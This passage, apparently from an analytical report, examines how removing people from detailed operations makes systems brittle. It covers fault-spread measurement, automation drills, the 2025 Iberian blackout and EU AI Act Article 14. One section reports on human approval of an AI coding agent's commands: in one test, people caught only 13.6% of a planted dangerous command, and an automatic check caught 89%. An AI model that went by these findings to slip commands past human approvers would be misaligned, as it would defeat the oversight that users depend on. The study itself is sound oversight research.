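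Steinhauer thinks the wave of patches is a phase companies have to go through. He compares it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. He hopes the number of patches will peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. That seems likely for old software, which contains a limited number of flaws. It is less certain for companies like the one studied by He et al., where developers now produce twice as many changes and people review a smaller share of them.

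## How can brittleness be found before a large failure?

A company that removes people from detailed work may run for years before a large failure reveals what they were doing. The operator of a plant, fleet or software service can look for brittleness earlier, in six steps. The best time to start is while the people are still there, because nobody can count their corrections after they leave.

1. Watch normal work and list every correction people make. This takes observers on several shifts, including nights, as well as machine logs.
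2. Estimate the share of faults that people absorb, using that list and the log of stops and incidents.
3. Estimate the spread ratio, λ, from fault records that include start times and, if possible, causes.
4. Compare the help available with the demand when many units fail together. This takes staffing by the hour, the minutes each repair needs, and a list of the units that share a power supply, network or program.
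5. Compare the time until a failure does harm with the time people need to restore the work by hand.
6. Switch the automation off in a controlled drill and measure what happens.

### Counting corrections

For each correction, observers should record what was wrong, who noticed, what they did and what would probably have happened otherwise. They should separately list the corrections that software makes, since those will continue after the people leave. They should include very brief corrections too. Network Rail's *Half Year Performance Report 2025* (2025) describes the largest performance losses on Britain's railways as the sum of many smaller ones.

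Suppose observers see 200 faults in a week. People correct 190 of them, or 95%, and the other ten stop the line. With a sample of that size, the true share corrected could easily be anywhere from 92% to 98%. The share left uncorrected could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 8%, a fourfold difference.

Some of the 190 faults would have done no harm if people had ignored them, like many of the malfunctions in airline cockpits. An operator can test this directly where it is safe. For an hour, the attendants on one line write down the faults they would normally correct, but correct only the dangerous ones. If 60% of those faults stop the line, about 114 of the 190 corrections mattered, and the share absorbed is 114 out of 124, or 92%. The test would reduce output by about half an hour's worth on the 50-station line described earlier.

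### Estimating the spread ratio

In the branching model, λ is the number of faults caused by other faults, divided by the total number of faults. If the records contain 100 faults and 40 were initial, earlier faults caused the other 60, and λ is 0.6. The estimate is rough with so few faults. Under the model's usual assumptions, the true value could be from about 0.45 to 0.75, which means an average of 1.8 to 4 faults for each initial one, counting the initial fault itself.

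Some industries already keep suitable records. EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, separates knock-on delays, which flights inherit from earlier flights, from delays with a new cause. In December 2025, the average departure was 14.0 minutes late, and 6.2 of those minutes were knock-on delay, a ratio of 0.44 measured in minutes instead of faults.

Most operators will have to work out for themselves which faults caused which. Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) did this for 14 years of Bonneville's transmission records in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, using the timing rules from Dobson's earlier work. They sorted 10,942 outages into 6,687 cascades and found a λ of 0.28. They counted every line that failed in the first moments of a cascade as an initial outage. Counting only one initial outage per cascade would have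 given a λ of 0.39. An operator therefore has to keep to one counting rule, because otherwise a change in λ may only reflect a change in the rule.

Timing rules can also lead engineers to mistake coincidences for causes. Suppose a plant has one fault an hour on average, and the faults are unrelated. If its engineers assume that any fault within ten minutes after another was caused by it, they will estimate λ at about 0.15. If production doubles and faults double with it, their estimate will rise to about 0.28, although no fault caused another. Engineers can correct for this by tracing the causes of a random sample of faults to see how often the timing rule was wrong.

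The λ measured from the records reflects how faults spread while people are still correcting them. To estimate *m*, the ratio without those corrections, the operator divides λ by the share of faults that people do not absorb. If λ is 0.6 and people absorb half the faults, *m* is 1.2, above the threshold of 1. But if people absorb only 35%, *m* is 0.92 and the cascades will still die out. Observers could easily misjudge the share absorbed by that much, so it is safer to remove people gradually and keep measuring λ than to rely on the estimate of *m*.

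The main advantage of λ is that operators can estimate it without data from any large failures. In *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*, Qi, Ju and Sun (2014) applied a more elaborate branching model to simulated blackouts. The model gave good estimates of how large cascades would become, and it needed far fewer cascades than counting the outcomes directly. Real faults are less tidy than simulated ones, so the benefit to an operator will probably be smaller.

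### Comparing help with demand, and harm with repair

Woods recommends measuring the risk of saturation by comparing remaining capacity with current and expected demands. A team's average workload is a poor measure of that risk, as Waymo's remote helpers found in San Francisco.

Suppose a plant has 60 gluing machines and three technicians, and a dip in the power supply stops 40 machines at once. Each takes one technician six minutes to restart, so the three technicians need 80 minutes. If the glue sets after 45 minutes, they will save 21 machines and lose 19. Saving all 40 would take six technicians. The plant could also use a slower glue or teach machine operators to do the restart.

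Past incidents can show whether a shortage of help is slowing recovery. *Data-driven quantification and visualization of resilience metrics of power distribution system* (2025) groups power outages that overlap in time, then examines how the time to restore them all changes with the number of outages. A steep rise would suggest that the number of repair crews is limiting recovery. Network Rail reports that when train companies had more crew available, the railway recovered faster from every kind of incident.

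The time to restore work by hand begins when the automation fails, so it includes the time to notice the failure, travel, find out what state the machines are in and get access. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, secures its internal systems with its own products. Its *Code Orange* explains that a network failure could therefore lock engineers out of the tools they needed to repair it, and that only a handful of people had emergency access. After two global outages in late 2025, Cloudflare created backup access to 18 key services.

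Average recovery times can also mislead. A plan that usually restores the manual work in 40 minutes will still fail one time in ten if harm begins after an hour and one recovery in ten takes longer than that. The time until the last repair varies too much to be a useful measure, so *The improvement in transmission resilience metrics from reduced outages or faster restoration* (2025) instead uses the time until crews have restored 95% of the failed equipment.

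### Switching the automation off

Software companies deliberately break their own systems to learn how the systems respond, a practice called *fault injection*. In 2014, Facebook shut down a whole data centre region for a day. Its head of engineering called the result "pretty boring", although not everything worked (Data Center Knowledge, *Facebook Turned Off Entire Data Center to Test Resiliency*, 2014). By 2023 the company, now called Meta, was taking a region offline every quarter as a drill (Meta, 2023).

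In Dropbox's account, *That time we unplugged a data center to test our disaster readiness*, Hardson-Hurley, Delinger and Pham (2022) explain that the script for moving its file-storage service from one location to another failed halfway in May 2020, causing 47 minutes of downtime. Dropbox then set up a dedicated team and practised the move every month instead of every quarter. The downtime for each move fell from eight or nine minutes at the start of 2021 to four or five in the second half of the year.

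The company also wanted to know whether it could keep running without San Jose, where most of its services had started. It tried the procedure first in Dallas, where it had two buildings and little critical work. Staff switched off the alarms and automatic repairs, then unplugged one building from the network. The service began to fail for users, and the team reconnected the building after about four minutes. Programs in the other building relied on equipment in the unplugged one, which nobody had expected. A few weeks later, the team moved the affected services away first, then unplugged both buildings for 30 minutes, and the service stayed available. In November 2021 it did the same with the three San Jose buildings. Users noticed nothing, though some internal services had unexpected problems.

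Finding that dependency was worth four minutes of trouble. But the San Jose test shows only that Dropbox could cope with losing the site after diverting its traffic elsewhere, and a real earthquake might not leave time to divert it.

Meta has since cut power to large production regions without taking protective action first, as *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes. It began with regions not yet in service, copies of real regions and its smallest live ones. Meta found that some programs needed each other to start, so none of them could restart after a complete shutdown. In another case, a shutdown signal switched off the software meant to pass it on, so other programs kept running. Engineers fixed both problems, but Meta gives no downtime figures and has not yet cut power this way to regions that serve live client traffic.

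These drills mostly test whether other computers can take over. Cloudflare came closer to testing people on 7 April 2026, when more than 200 staff practised using the emergency access. It hasn't published how long they took or how many succeeded, so the drill is limited evidence that they are ready.

A factory or hospital should test whether its staff can do the work without the automation. It could start by switching the automation off on one line or ward for an hour, after agreeing on when to stop the test. The useful measurements are the time until someone takes the first correct action, the hourly output by hand, the number of mistakes and the number of people needed. Delta's weight-and-balance failure was an unplanned version of this test. Where switching off the automation would be dangerous, as in a nuclear plant, the test has to be run in a simulator.

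Managers who know the date of a drill may put their best people on that shift. Dropbox once kept the date secret and gave staff only an hour to prepare. Operators should also repeat the drill as they lose staff who used to do the work by hand.

### Ruling out other causes

If failures get worse after a company removes people, the loss of their judgement is only one possible cause. The records may help distinguish it from the others.

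| Possible cause | What to look for | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Lost human judgement | The machines produce as many faults per item, but more of them stop work, especially the kinds staff used to correct | Put people back on one line for a few weeks |
| Higher volume | Delays grow mostly in busy hours | Compare hours with the same volume |
| Thinner stocks | The same fault stops neighbouring steps sooner | Restore the old buffer in one place |
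| Tighter coupling | Faults spread between steps that the company has recently linked | Compare linked steps with separate ones |
| Newer equipment | Initial faults rise, then decline over several months | Compare with equally new machines that people attend |

A small increase in volume can cause a large increase in delay when workers are already busy. According to AVweb's *European Air Traffic Delays Rise, Cost Billions*, an airline association found that European flights increased by only 6.7% from 2015 to 2024, while minutes of air traffic delay more than doubled. The association mostly blames shortages of controllers and capacity. It may be right, but the two figures don't prove it. In the simplest queueing model, if someone who is busy 90% of the time gets 6.7% more work, the average wait becomes about 2.7 times as long.

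Conditions also affect λ. Dobson and colleagues found that it was 0.36 in peak hours and 0.25 at other times, and 0.55 in cascades involving bad weather and 0.13 in the rest. The weather figures exaggerate the difference, partly because storms cause many separate outages close together. The researchers also classed a cascade as weather-related if any of its outages had a weather code, which is more likely in a long cascade. An operator still has to allow for the weather, because if weather-related cascades rose from 21% of the total, as in these records, to 40%, the overall λ would rise from 0.28 to about 0.37 with no change in staffing.

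Comparing sites that automate at different times can remove some of these influences. Suppose two factories each have 20 stops per 10,000 items. One removes its attendants in January, and by June it has 32 stops. The other keeps its attendants and has 26, perhaps because both factories are busier. The difference of six is the estimated effect of removing the attendants. When the second factory removes its attendants in July, its rate should also rise by about six. If it doesn't, something else probably affected the first factory's rate.

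This comparison works only if the factories would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Managers may start with the site that has the best machines, or install new equipment in the same month that the attendants leave. The result then mixes the effect of removing the attendants with the effect of the machines. It would help to install the new equipment at both sites and keep the attendants at one of them for longer.

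The causes of an improvement can be hard to separate, as they were in European aviation in 2025. The average departure delay fell from 17.5 minutes to 14.7, and a reduction in knock-on delay accounted for 1.5 minutes of that, according to EUROCONTROL's *Data Snapshot #59 on better "first wave" performance*. EUROCONTROL had given priority to the first flights of the day, whose delays can affect every later flight by the same aircraft. This may well have helped, but airlines also changed their schedules and closed gates earlier that year, and the whole network made a special effort after a poor 2024, so we can't tell from the figures how much each change contributed.

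### Why a quiet record shows little

The number of failures can fall while the damage grows, as it did on the night-time production line described earlier. An operator should therefore record the size and duration of each failure. In *Reducing passenger rail delays*, the National Audit Office (2008) found that incidents with outside causes, such as vandalism and bad weather, were less common on British railways than other kinds but caused an average of 45 minutes of delay, about twice as much as infrastructure faults. Many involved the emergency services, which limited what railway staff could do.

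Large failures vary so much in size that a few of them can dominate any average. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, studied the customer minutes lost in blackouts at five American utilities. They propose an index that adds up the logarithms of the large blackouts' sizes, so a blackout ten times larger adds only a fixed amount more. If blackout sizes follow a power law, an index without logarithms would need at least 100 times as many large blackouts to be equally accurate at four of the utilities, which means at least 200 years of data where the logarithmic index needs two.

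The problem is milder for the number of outages in each event. For one utility in the north-eastern United States, *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) finds that the logarithmic index needs 2.1 years and the plain index needs 11.7 years.

Logarithms help detect a trend, but they give little weight to the disasters an operator most wants to avoid. They also cannot make up for having very few events. The index for customer minutes needs about 200 large blackouts to reduce its standard error to 10%. The five utilities had between 40 and 134 a year because the researchers set a low threshold for "large". A factory with two serious stops a year would take a century to record 200.

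A record with no large failures is even less informative. Suppose an operation has one large failure every ten years on average, and removing its staff doubles the rate. The chance of five years without a large failure would be 61% with the staff and 37% without them, so such a record would be unsurprising in either case. It would take about 30 years without a large failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in ten years. Ten similar sites could provide the same evidence in three years if their failures were independent, but they are not independent if one program runs all the sites.

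### A protocol for deciding what to automate

In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) propose a formal protocol for estimating the risk before a company automates a job. They work at an AI laboratory belonging to the bank Santander, but the protocol is not the bank's official policy. A job must first offer a saving of at least 15%. It then gets four risk scores between 0 and 1, for lost know-how, lost resilience, exposure to regulation and lost trust. Each score must be below 0.70, and their weighted average must be below 0.60.

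The resilience score has three parts:

resilience risk = 0.35 × recovery + 0.35 × adversarial + 0.30 × correlation

The recovery part is higher if there is no manual fallback and the company can tolerate little downtime. The adversarial part depends on whether the job detects new kinds of threat and how often its cases go to a person. Correlation rises with the number of automated systems that depend on the job.

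One example is a loan-approval job with no manual fallback, a tolerance of 24 hours' downtime and three dependent systems. It does not detect new threats, and 20% of its cases go to a person. Its three component scores are 0.64, 0.58 and 0.60, which give an overall score of 0.61, so the job passes. The British version still wouldn't be fully automated, because its regulatory score is 0.85. Under the protocol, AI would do the work and a person would supervise it.

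The three parts are so similar that no choice of weights that add up to one could raise the loan job's score above 0.64. The threshold affects the result much more, since lowering it from 0.70 to 0.60 would make the job fail. Different answers to the protocol's questions could also change the result. By its formulas, the job would fail if the company could tolerate only six hours of downtime, or if five systems depended on the job instead of three.

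The exact threshold has little support. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues chose the weights by consensus within their laboratory. They based the thresholds partly on financial regulation and partly on how well the protocol handled four examples of their own, so its success on those examples is weak evidence that it works. They acknowledge that they have no results yet from testing it against past automation decisions, and that two analysts might answer some of the questions differently.

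One part of the formula seems to be reversed. It gives a job that detects new threats today a lower risk score than one that doesn't, so the protocol treats that job as safer to automate. If the loan officers in the example were good at spotting new kinds of fraud, the score would fall from 0.61 to 0.44, even though the bank would have more to lose by removing them.

The protocol also flags a process in which at least 80% of the working time is automated, unless regulations require a person at some step. But that person might approve everything without checking. The questions about manual fallback, tolerable downtime and dependent systems are still worth asking, and a bank could answer them with measurements from a drill instead of estimates.

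## Where is it worth keeping people in detailed operations?

An operator that has measured its faults and tested its manual fallback still has to decide who or what should handle the next fault. There is a good case for giving that job to people who work on single steps.

People who work in the details of an operation every day can correct faults that nobody foresaw, such as a torn label or an odd noise. They also keep the skills needed when the automation fails, and they may notice a slow change before any alarm sounds. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from an American research institute for the power industry, describes how experienced grid operators can tell that a system is under strain because it responds unusually to a routine switching action.

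These benefits support each other. An attendant who clears the same jam three times in a morning learns how the machine behaves and may suspect a worn part that a technician called out once a month would probably miss. But people can be too slow or stop paying attention. They sometimes make a good machine's results worse, and some operations do very well without them.

### A blackout too fast for its operators

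At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. It was the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first to begin with excessive voltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators. Engineers from Austria and Hungary led the panel of 49 members from grid operators and regulators.

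The voltage on a grid depends partly on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Many generators can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, and so can *shunt reactors*, large coils that Spain's operators connected and disconnected by hand. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence of events from the panel's report.

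1. Between 12:03 and 12:22, power on the grid swung back and forth in two episodes. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. They had disconnected some reactors while the swings were pulling the voltage down.
2. From 12:32:00 the voltage climbed. Large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Their settings tied reactive power to output, so they absorbed less of it just when the grid needed them to absorb more.
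3. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected to protect itself, which cut off 355 megawatts of generation.
4. At 12:33:16 the grid lost another 727 megawatts near Badajoz, and within two more seconds a further 928 megawatts across several provinces. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again and more generators disconnected.
5. From 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe. The last link to France failed at 12:33:24.

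The last link was lost only 27 seconds after the transformer disconnected. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and ENTSO-E concludes that operators could not connect the rest by hand in time. According to pv magazine, the operators also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power they needed from generators and what they were getting.

This is direct evidence against having a person perform that step. The panel recommends controlling the reactors automatically, as other countries already do. EPRI reports that France has automated about half of its comparable equipment. During a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022, 35 such devices switched automatically in quick succession and helped prevent a collapse.

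Automation did not prevent the blackout in Spain and Portugal either. Both countries had systems that automatically disconnect customers in an emergency, and these worked as designed. But their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation. When the voltage is too high, disconnecting customers tends to raise it further.

### What people could have done earlier

People had hours to act before 12:32, and even longer to change the rules. Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, while most of Europe stops at 420. Some generators only had to stay connected up to 435, so the grid could reach the voltage at which they were allowed to disconnect without exceeding its own limit. Some also disconnected at voltages the rules required them to withstand. Someone checking each plant's protective settings might have found this, and the panel now recommends a check after every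 unexpected disconnection, however small.

Spain's government also criticised a decision from the night before. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had asked ten thermal power plants to be available in case of voltage problems. One withdrew at 8 p.m., and Red Eléctrica did not replace it. According to Argus Media's *TSO error, generation loss led to blackout* (2025), the minister responsible said this left less voltage control than the company had calculated that morning. Red Eléctrica (2026) replies that the European report does not list its scheduling among the causes, and that every analysis showed the system meeting the legal security criteria. Both accounts could be accurate, since a grid can meet all its criteria and still have little margin against a failure they don't cover.

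By about 10:30 that morning, the voltage was high enough to disconnect some large customers. EPRI points out that grid operators elsewhere would typically respond by starting hydroelectric units, which can begin controlling voltage quickly. Spain's operators relied on switching equipment by hand, and took more than a hundred actions that affected voltage over the morning. In one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed the settings of a high-voltage link. The software that predicts the effects of such actions typically runs only every five to fifteen minutes, so operators who switch this quickly may be working from outdated predictions.

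In recorded calls, the operators discussed a shortage of suitable generators in the south. They said the market's ranking of plants by price was an obstacle to starting more. It is unclear from the recordings whether they thought they were allowed to override the ranking.

The power companies that paid for EPRI's review, Iberdrola and Endesa, have an interest in drawing attention to the grid operator's decisions. But the panel's own simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The simulations do not establish that one more thermal plant would have been enough.

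The blackout is therefore a reason to automate the switch but keep people who can recognise a shrinking margin and spend money to restore it. People were also essential to the recovery. Several attempts to restart Spanish regions from their own power stations failed, and the transmission grid was not fully restored until about 4 a.m. The panel wants realistic restart tests, and joint training for the organisations involved, at least every three years.

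### Approving without looking

A person with plenty of time may still not use it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. When the agent presents whole plans instead, users reject 39% of them.

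Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who did programming tasks in an artificial environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automatic check blocked the same command in 937 cases, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automatic check did not get worse.

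Requiring a person's approval as well as the automatic check's would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, because testers refused only six of the 116 that the check missed. If their refusals had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. They recognised far fewer commands than the check did, and those seem to have been mostly ones it also caught.

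Anthropic sells the product and has a reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. The results do not include how often the check blocked something harmless. Still, the catch rate was only 13.6%, so real users could do much better and still do badly.

Psychologists call this kind of overreliance *automation bias*. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the automation did not alert them, from errors of commission, in which they follow its wrong directions. In 2016, the driver in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot was watching a film and had ignored several alerts. Weeks earlier, Tesla's president had written that he was missing motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails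 and calls.

The British Post Office made an error of commission on a much larger scale when it relied on a faulty accounting system to prosecute 736 people who ran its branches. Accepting the system's figures meant believing that hundreds of these people were thieves. A bias against automation can also cause harm, as it did in a case Kahn and colleagues discuss involving the US Navy's AEGIS weapons system.

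The best reply to this objection is that approving a long series of requests is an unusually bad job for a person. The work goes on whether or not they look, and almost every request is harmless. By contrast, an attendant who straightens a bracket has to look at it. Users' treatment of plans also suggests that they pay attention when they have a real choice, although they may reject a good plan because they want something else. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the agent work alone on his own code but reads each review it writes of a colleague's code before the review goes out. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

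### When a person makes the result worse

Adding an attentive person to a good machine can also lower performance. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. People working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

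Whether combining people and AI helped depended on which was better at the task alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. People overruled the AI too often when it was right. In another experiment, on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who are better at a task seem to be better at judging when to accept advice about it. Compared with the better of the two working alone, combinations also did worse on decisions than on creative work such as writing, though few of the experiments covered creative work.

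A later study of doctors fits this pattern. Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors difficult questions about how to treat patients. Doctors who could use GPT-4, by then an old model, scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only conventional sources, but no higher than GPT-4 by itself. The permission experiment is a more extreme case, because the automatic check was so much better than the testers that they could add almost nothing.

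These findings cast serious doubt on the idea that a person always makes automation safer. As models improve, they will be better than people at more tasks, and a person who can overrule them will do harm more often. But the experiments mostly measured average accuracy on ordinary cases, and did not test whether people prevent rare disasters, restart a stopped line or notice that the task has changed. A person who makes slightly more mistakes on ordinary cases could still be worth keeping for those reasons, but we would need evidence that they do prevent disasters.

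Dividing the cases between the AI and people would often be better than having a person check them all. If the AI is better at reading invoices and people are better at handling damaged parcels, a company can give the invoices to the AI and the parcels to people. The difficulty is recognising an unusual case in time to send it to a person.

### Trains and taxis without drivers

Some automated operations have a good record without an attendant at each machine. Driverless metros have carried passengers since the early 1980s. Their trains run on closed tracks, often behind platform doors, so they encounter far fewer surprises than vehicles on a road. Cohen and colleagues at Imperial College London (2015) found that automated lines could be very reliable with 30% to 70% fewer staff. Automated lines also don't have to cancel a train when a driver is ill, and they can add trains quickly when demand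 rises.

A driverless line can have fewer delays than a line with drivers but take longer to recover from each one. Suppose a line with drivers has 30 delays a month averaging 5 minutes, and a driverless line has 10 averaging 12 minutes. The driverless line loses 120 minutes instead of 150, but passengers on a delayed train wait more than twice as long. Nobody seems to have published a good comparison of recovery times on otherwise similar lines, so we don't know whether real metros follow this pattern.

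In July 2014, Vancouver's driverless SkyTrain stopped twice in five days, the second time because an electrician accidentally cut power to the control system. Some passengers forced the doors open and walked along the track. Staff had to get to the trains and re-enter them into the control system one at a time, and the second stoppage lasted about five hours. Trains on London's Docklands Light Railway also drive themselves, but each carries a member of staff who can drive it by hand.

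Driverless taxis are a harder test, because city streets are much more varied. In Waymo's own comparisons, its cars have roughly 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The company chose the method, but American rules require it to report crashes, so outsiders can check much of the data. Deaths are harder to compare, because American drivers have very roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and it takes many hundreds of millions of miles to tell two such rates apart.

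Waymo's injury record is strong evidence against a general rule that someone should oversee each machine. A driver in every car would be such an overseer, and drivers get tired, drunk and distracted. The same cars blocked junctions in the San Francisco power cut, but the injuries avoided every day very likely matter more than an occasional evening of blocked streets. Waymo has good reason to keep drivers out of its cars and to have people nearby who can move a stuck one.

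### Conditions for keeping people in the details

The objections leave a narrower case for operation-level oversight. A person is most likely to be worth having when four conditions hold.

- **The faults vary.** If the same jam occurs every day, an engineer can usually remove its cause or automate the remedy. People have more of an advantage with faults that nobody has listed.
- **There is time to act.** The time has to cover noticing the fault, understanding it and correcting it. Spain's operators had hours to increase their reserves but less than half a minute once the large disconnections began.
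- **The person does part of the work.** Loading a machine or preparing a dose keeps someone's attention on the details and maintains the skill that supervisors tend to lose.
- **The person may stop or bypass the automation.** An attendant who needs a manager's permission to spend money or lose output may wait until it is too late.

Pharmacists who check prescriptions on a hospital ward meet all four conditions. Someone who clicks "approve" on an agent's commands has time and authority but does little of the work. The technician whose router installation led to the American ground stop met the conditions fairly well, but he went ahead because he did not know about the fault in the fibre line. People therefore also need the relevant information, and a good display may help more than a second person.

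Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose a similar division for critical infrastructure. They would leave millisecond balancing of a power grid entirely to machines and have a person supervise steady operation. When a service is being restored after a failure, a person would have to approve each important step. In a crisis, people would set the AI's goals and limits. The scheme draws on earlier research and standards, but they have not tested it in a working plant. It is still a useful reminder that one operation may need different levels of oversight at different times.

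### Alternatives to a person on the spot

Other remedies can do some of the same work, often more cheaply.

| Alternative | What it does well | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Buffers | Keep other steps running through short stops | Long stops, and the fault itself |
| Isolated cells, each able to work alone | Keep a fault in one cell from reaching the rest | Mistakes in a program that all the cells share |
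| Automatic cut-outs | Disconnect faulty equipment within a fraction of a second | Faults nobody foresaw, and healthy equipment disconnected by mistake |
| Staged release of new software | Reveals a shared mistake while few cases are affected | Faults that appear only at full volume or in rare conditions |
| Rotation through manual work | Keeps people able to take over | Small faults that occur when nobody is there |

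The best choice depends on how the operation fails. Cut-outs suit a power grid, where a person would react too slowly, but AWS's engineers had to turn off a cut-out because it kept removing working servers. Isolated cells would have helped the FAA contain its router failure.

Staged release is the most direct remedy for a wrong central rule, and it uses people's judgement where it has the greatest effect. Suppose a benefits office has a new program that will get 5% of claims wrong. If it applies the program to all 10,000 claims at once, about 500 people will get a wrong decision. If it starts with 1,000 claims and an officer carefully checks 50 of them at random, or one in 200 of all claims, the officer has about a 92% chance of finding at least one error. By then about 50 claimants will have wrong decisions, which the office can correct before it continues.

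Staged release works only if the office acts on what the officer finds. Australia's government kept using income averaging despite years of warnings. Staged release also needs an officer who can still decide a claim without the program, so it works well with rotation.

### Comparing the cost of staff with the expected loss

A company can compare these options by estimating what each would save. For example, if a packaging line runs 8,000 hours a year and an attendant costs $40 an hour, staffing the line the whole time costs $320,000 a year.

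1. Without an attendant, 300 small faults a year each stop the line for half an hour, and an hour's stop costs $1,000. An attendant would correct these faults almost immediately and so save $150,000.
2. A major failure costs $2 million. Its yearly probability is 10% without an attendant and 4% with one, so the attendant saves another $120,000 on average.
3. The attendant's own mistakes cost $20,000 a year.
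4. Buffers would cost $50,000 a year and prevent 60% of the loss from short stops, but none of the major failures.

The attendant's net benefit is $250,000, which is less than the wages. But faults occur only about once every 27 hours, so one person could look after two such lines and would rarely face faults on both at once.

| Arrangement | Benefit per line | Cost per line | Net gain per line |
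|---|---|---|---|
| One attendant for each line | $250,000 | $320,000 | −$70,000 |
| One attendant for two lines | $250,000 | $160,000 | +$90,000 |
| Buffers only | $90,000 | $50,000 | +$40,000 |
| Buffers and one attendant for two lines | $250,000 | $210,000 | +$40,000 |

The shared attendant is the best option. Adding buffers as well would waste $50,000, because the attendant already prevents the short stops that the buffers would cover. A company that compared only a full-time attendant with having no attendant would conclude that people were too expensive and overlook the option of sharing one.

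The ranking depends heavily on how much the attendant reduces major failures. If a shared attendant had no effect on them, the arrangement would lose $30,000 a year per line, and buffers would be the best choice. The shared attendant is better than buffers only if it lowers the yearly chance of a major failure by more than 3.5 percentage points. No single line has enough major failures to measure such a small change, so the company would have to rely on drills and records from many similar lines.

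The attendant would meet a fault only about every 13 hours across the two lines. Someone with nothing else to do would soon stop paying attention, so the company should give them other work beside the machines, such as loading materials, inspecting parts or making minor repairs. That work might cover part of their wages. The calculation also leaves out harm to people outside the company. If a major failure would injure neighbours or cut off a hospital's supplies, the company should count that loss, and a regulator may have to make sure it does.

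### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include safety components used to run electricity, gas, water and road traffic. Providers will have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to each system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

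The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output in any given case, and to stop the system in a safe state. Article 14 also requires that they be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and most still approved the dangerous command.

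No company has to comply with these rules yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. These dates apply to the part of the Act that contains Article 14, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready.

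Article 14 gives people the right to override individual outputs, but for most systems it does not require them to check every one. A supervisor who watches many machines, understands them and can stop them could satisfy it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless this is considered disproportionate under national or EU law for policing, migration, border control or asylum.

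Two people who confirm matches all day may become as inattentive as people who approve an agent's commands, especially if each expects the other to look carefully. Article 14 requires them to have competence, training and authority but does not set a minimum share of wrong matches they must catch. An organisation could measure the share they catch by occasionally inserting a known false match.

The Omnibus also limits which industrial systems count as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) excludes a system from being a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of automation, performance or quality control, but includes it if its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that schedules work on a packaging line would normally fall outside Article 14, even if its failure could stop production all night. A program that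 halts a press when someone's hand is in the way would be a safety component, and Article 14 would apply to it if the press also needs an outside safety assessment.
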